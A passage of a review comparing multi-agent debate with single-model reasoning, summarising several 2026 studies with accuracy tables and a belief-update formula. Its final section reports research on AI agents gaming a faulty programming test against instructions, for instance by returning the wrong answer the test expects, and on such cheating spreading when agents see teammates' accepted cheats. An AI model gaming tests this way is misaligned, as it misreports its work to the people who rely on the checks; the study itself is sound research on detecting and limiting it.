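The redundancy argument is therefore most convincing when a strong reasoning model has plenty of tokens and the other agents would be copies of it with the same information. Even then, it justifies dropping the messages between agents but not the sampling of separate answers. The argument fails when agents have different evidence or abilities, and it may not hold for a model that can't use a long reasoning trace well.

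### Systems that combine the two approaches

#### Training a model on its own disagreements

In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), Chenxi Liu, Yanshuo Chen and colleagues trained one model both to solve problems alone and to judge between conflicting solutions. The model first writes eight solutions to a problem. The training program then picks two of them, shows both to the model and asks for a final answer. In the better version of the method, it picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. At both stages, a right answer earns +1 and a wrong answer −1.

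The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Measure | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-debate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| Vote among five first answers | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Vote after the five agents debate once | 53.6% | 61.6% |

Training a model on its own disagreements did not make external debate redundant. Compared with a vote, debate raised that model's score by 4.9 points, while it lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.6.

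This still doesn't show that debate is the best use of the tokens, because the debate produced ten answers and the vote only five. In a separate test of the same model, a vote among 32 answers (four on one benchmark) averaged 65.0%, so a vote among more answers might have matched the debate.

Chenxi Liu and colleagues also explain mathematically why ordinary debate often achieves little. Suppose an agent has S units of belief, with a share p on the right answer. In each round it adds units to the answers it reads from the team, and a further m units based on its own criticism of them. If a share q of the m units goes to the right answer, the agent's expected new share is

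p′ = p + m(q − p) / (S + C)

where C is the total number of units added in that round. The formula assumes that the answers the agent reads are right with the same probability p.

If the agent's criticism is no better than its existing belief, q equals p and the debate changes nothing on average. Suppose instead that S is 10, p is 0.5, m is 2 and q is 0.8, and that the agent adds one unit for each of five answers. Then C is 7, and p rises by 0.6/17, or about 0.035. In the next round S is 17, so the same advantage in criticism would add only 0.6/24, or 0.025. The agents' answers also become more alike, so the final vote helps less. This would explain why accuracy in most of the tests rose in the early rounds and then fell.

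#### Teaching one model from a team's debates

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) moved the computation for debate to training, instead of running a debate each time a question is answered. They had five agents debate and kept the reasoning that led to right answers, giving priority to cases where an agent corrected its own mistake after criticism. They then trained single models on this reasoning.

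The trained models were on average 4.8% more accurate than before, but slightly less accurate than an actual debate. The gains averaged 4% to 6% on problems like those in training and 1% to 3% on others. They were smallest on medical questions, which depend more on knowing facts. Training the models to imitate the debates gave uneven results, while rewarding them for each sound step was more reliable.

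This suggests that a single model can learn something useful from a team, but it is less clear that the benefit came from the debate. In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the models they taught had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. A small model might learn as much from the larger model's solo work, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained that way.

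#### Passing one trace between models

Xu Liu, Jungang Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking*, kept a single trace but let three different models take turns writing it. Their models, each with about 8 billion parameters, answer questions about images. The system tracks the writer's confidence with

z = (W − μ) / σ

where W is the average log-probability that the model gave its last 16 tokens, and μ and σ are that model's usual average and spread. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ makes the models comparable, since some are habitually more confident than others. When z falls below −0.3, all three models draft the next 16 tokens, and the most confident one continues the trace.

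| Test | Best single model | Vote | Debate | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| LogicVista | 54.2% | 55.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| MMStar | 68.1% | 71.0% | 73.2% | 72.0% |
| HallusionBench | 73.6% | 74.1% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| Average tokens | about 1,700 | about 7,800 | about 25,600 | about 4,900 |

The debate, whose agents used different reasoning strategies, was the most accurate method on three of the four tests. The relay was nearly as accurate as the debate with about a fifth of the tokens, and it slightly outperformed the vote with fewer tokens. Here the variety came from different models rather than from simulated voices, and it didn't require separate conversations.

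One of the three models, MiniCPM-V, needed only about 600 tokens to answer a MathVista question alone. The relay's token budget on that test would have covered a vote among about eight MiniCPM-V answers, but the main comparison doesn't include such a vote. Choosing the next writer by confidence is also risky, because a model can be confident and wrong.

### The case for organised teams

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by Evans and colleagues, agrees with the redundancy argument that reasoning models already contain a society of thought, but draws the opposite lesson. It calls the output of that society a single conversation, "an AI town hall transcript". Effective human groups also have hierarchy, specialised roles, a division of labour and organised disagreement. The article proposes building these into AI systems, with several parallel lines of discussion that split and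 rejoin.

The article imagines an agent that starts an internal debate when it meets a hard problem. A perspective that can't solve its part of the problem starts a smaller society of its own, which disappears once it has an answer. The article argues that developers of larger systems should put as much effort into institutions as into the agents themselves. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, no matter who fills them. Similarly, governments could use AI systems with their own explicit values to audit a company's hiring software.

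The main objection to comparing groups of agents with human organisations is that they face different problems. A company has managers partly because nobody can read everything its staff write, and specialists because people take years to learn a trade. Copies of one model already have the same skills and can often read the same text. The comparison works better for long tasks, where the material won't fit into one model's context and has to be divided. Even so, Tran and Kiela's sequential team, a small hierarchy of a planner and workers, usually did worse than one agent with the same budget.

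Evans and colleagues also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of larger agent societies. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Moltbook's more than two million agents were collectively intelligent, meaning that the group could outperform its best member working alone. The researchers added agents that looked like ordinary users but posted tasks with known answers. Some tasks were very difficult exam questions, others required combining facts from several contributors, and the simplest was to continue a count.

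The network did far worse on the difficult questions than leading models alone. Most posts received no reply, even in the counting task, and discussions rarely went beyond one. When agents responded to the scattered facts, they often combined them correctly, so the main problem was that they hardly interacted.

Evans and colleagues could fairly answer that Moltbook lacks the roles and institutions they recommend. The test suggests that a large population is not enough, but it doesn't show that a well-designed organisation would fail. They still have no working example on this scale, and the article reports no experiment comparing an organised team with a single model.

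Their argument about oversight doesn't depend on teams being more accurate. Even if one model answers as accurately as ten agents, a company may want a separate agent to check its work. How well this check protects the company depends on how agents respond to one another's mistakes.

### When cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a drawback of letting agents read one another's work. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Agents could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade this cheating. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had usually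 labelled as accepted or rejected.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A first cheat is also more likely in a larger team. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%.

A single model can copy cheats too. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Seeing a successful cheat therefore mattered more than whether it came from another agent. A model that finds a cheat in a long trace may well keep using it.

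Separating agents can even reduce repeated cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

The experiments also give some support to Evans and colleagues' idea of separate roles. A reviewer running the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model that often cheats as a worker can recognise cheating when it reviews. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although nearly all of them saw it labelled rejected. The reviewer could keep bad code out of the finished product without stopping the next agent from imitating it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would reduce this imitation.

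Warnings worked better when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once a cheat in the record had been labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent read the code of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem no agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

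A debate depends on agents adopting a teammate's ideas when the teammate is right, but the same readiness lets a bad shortcut spread. Models differ in how readily they copy a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.
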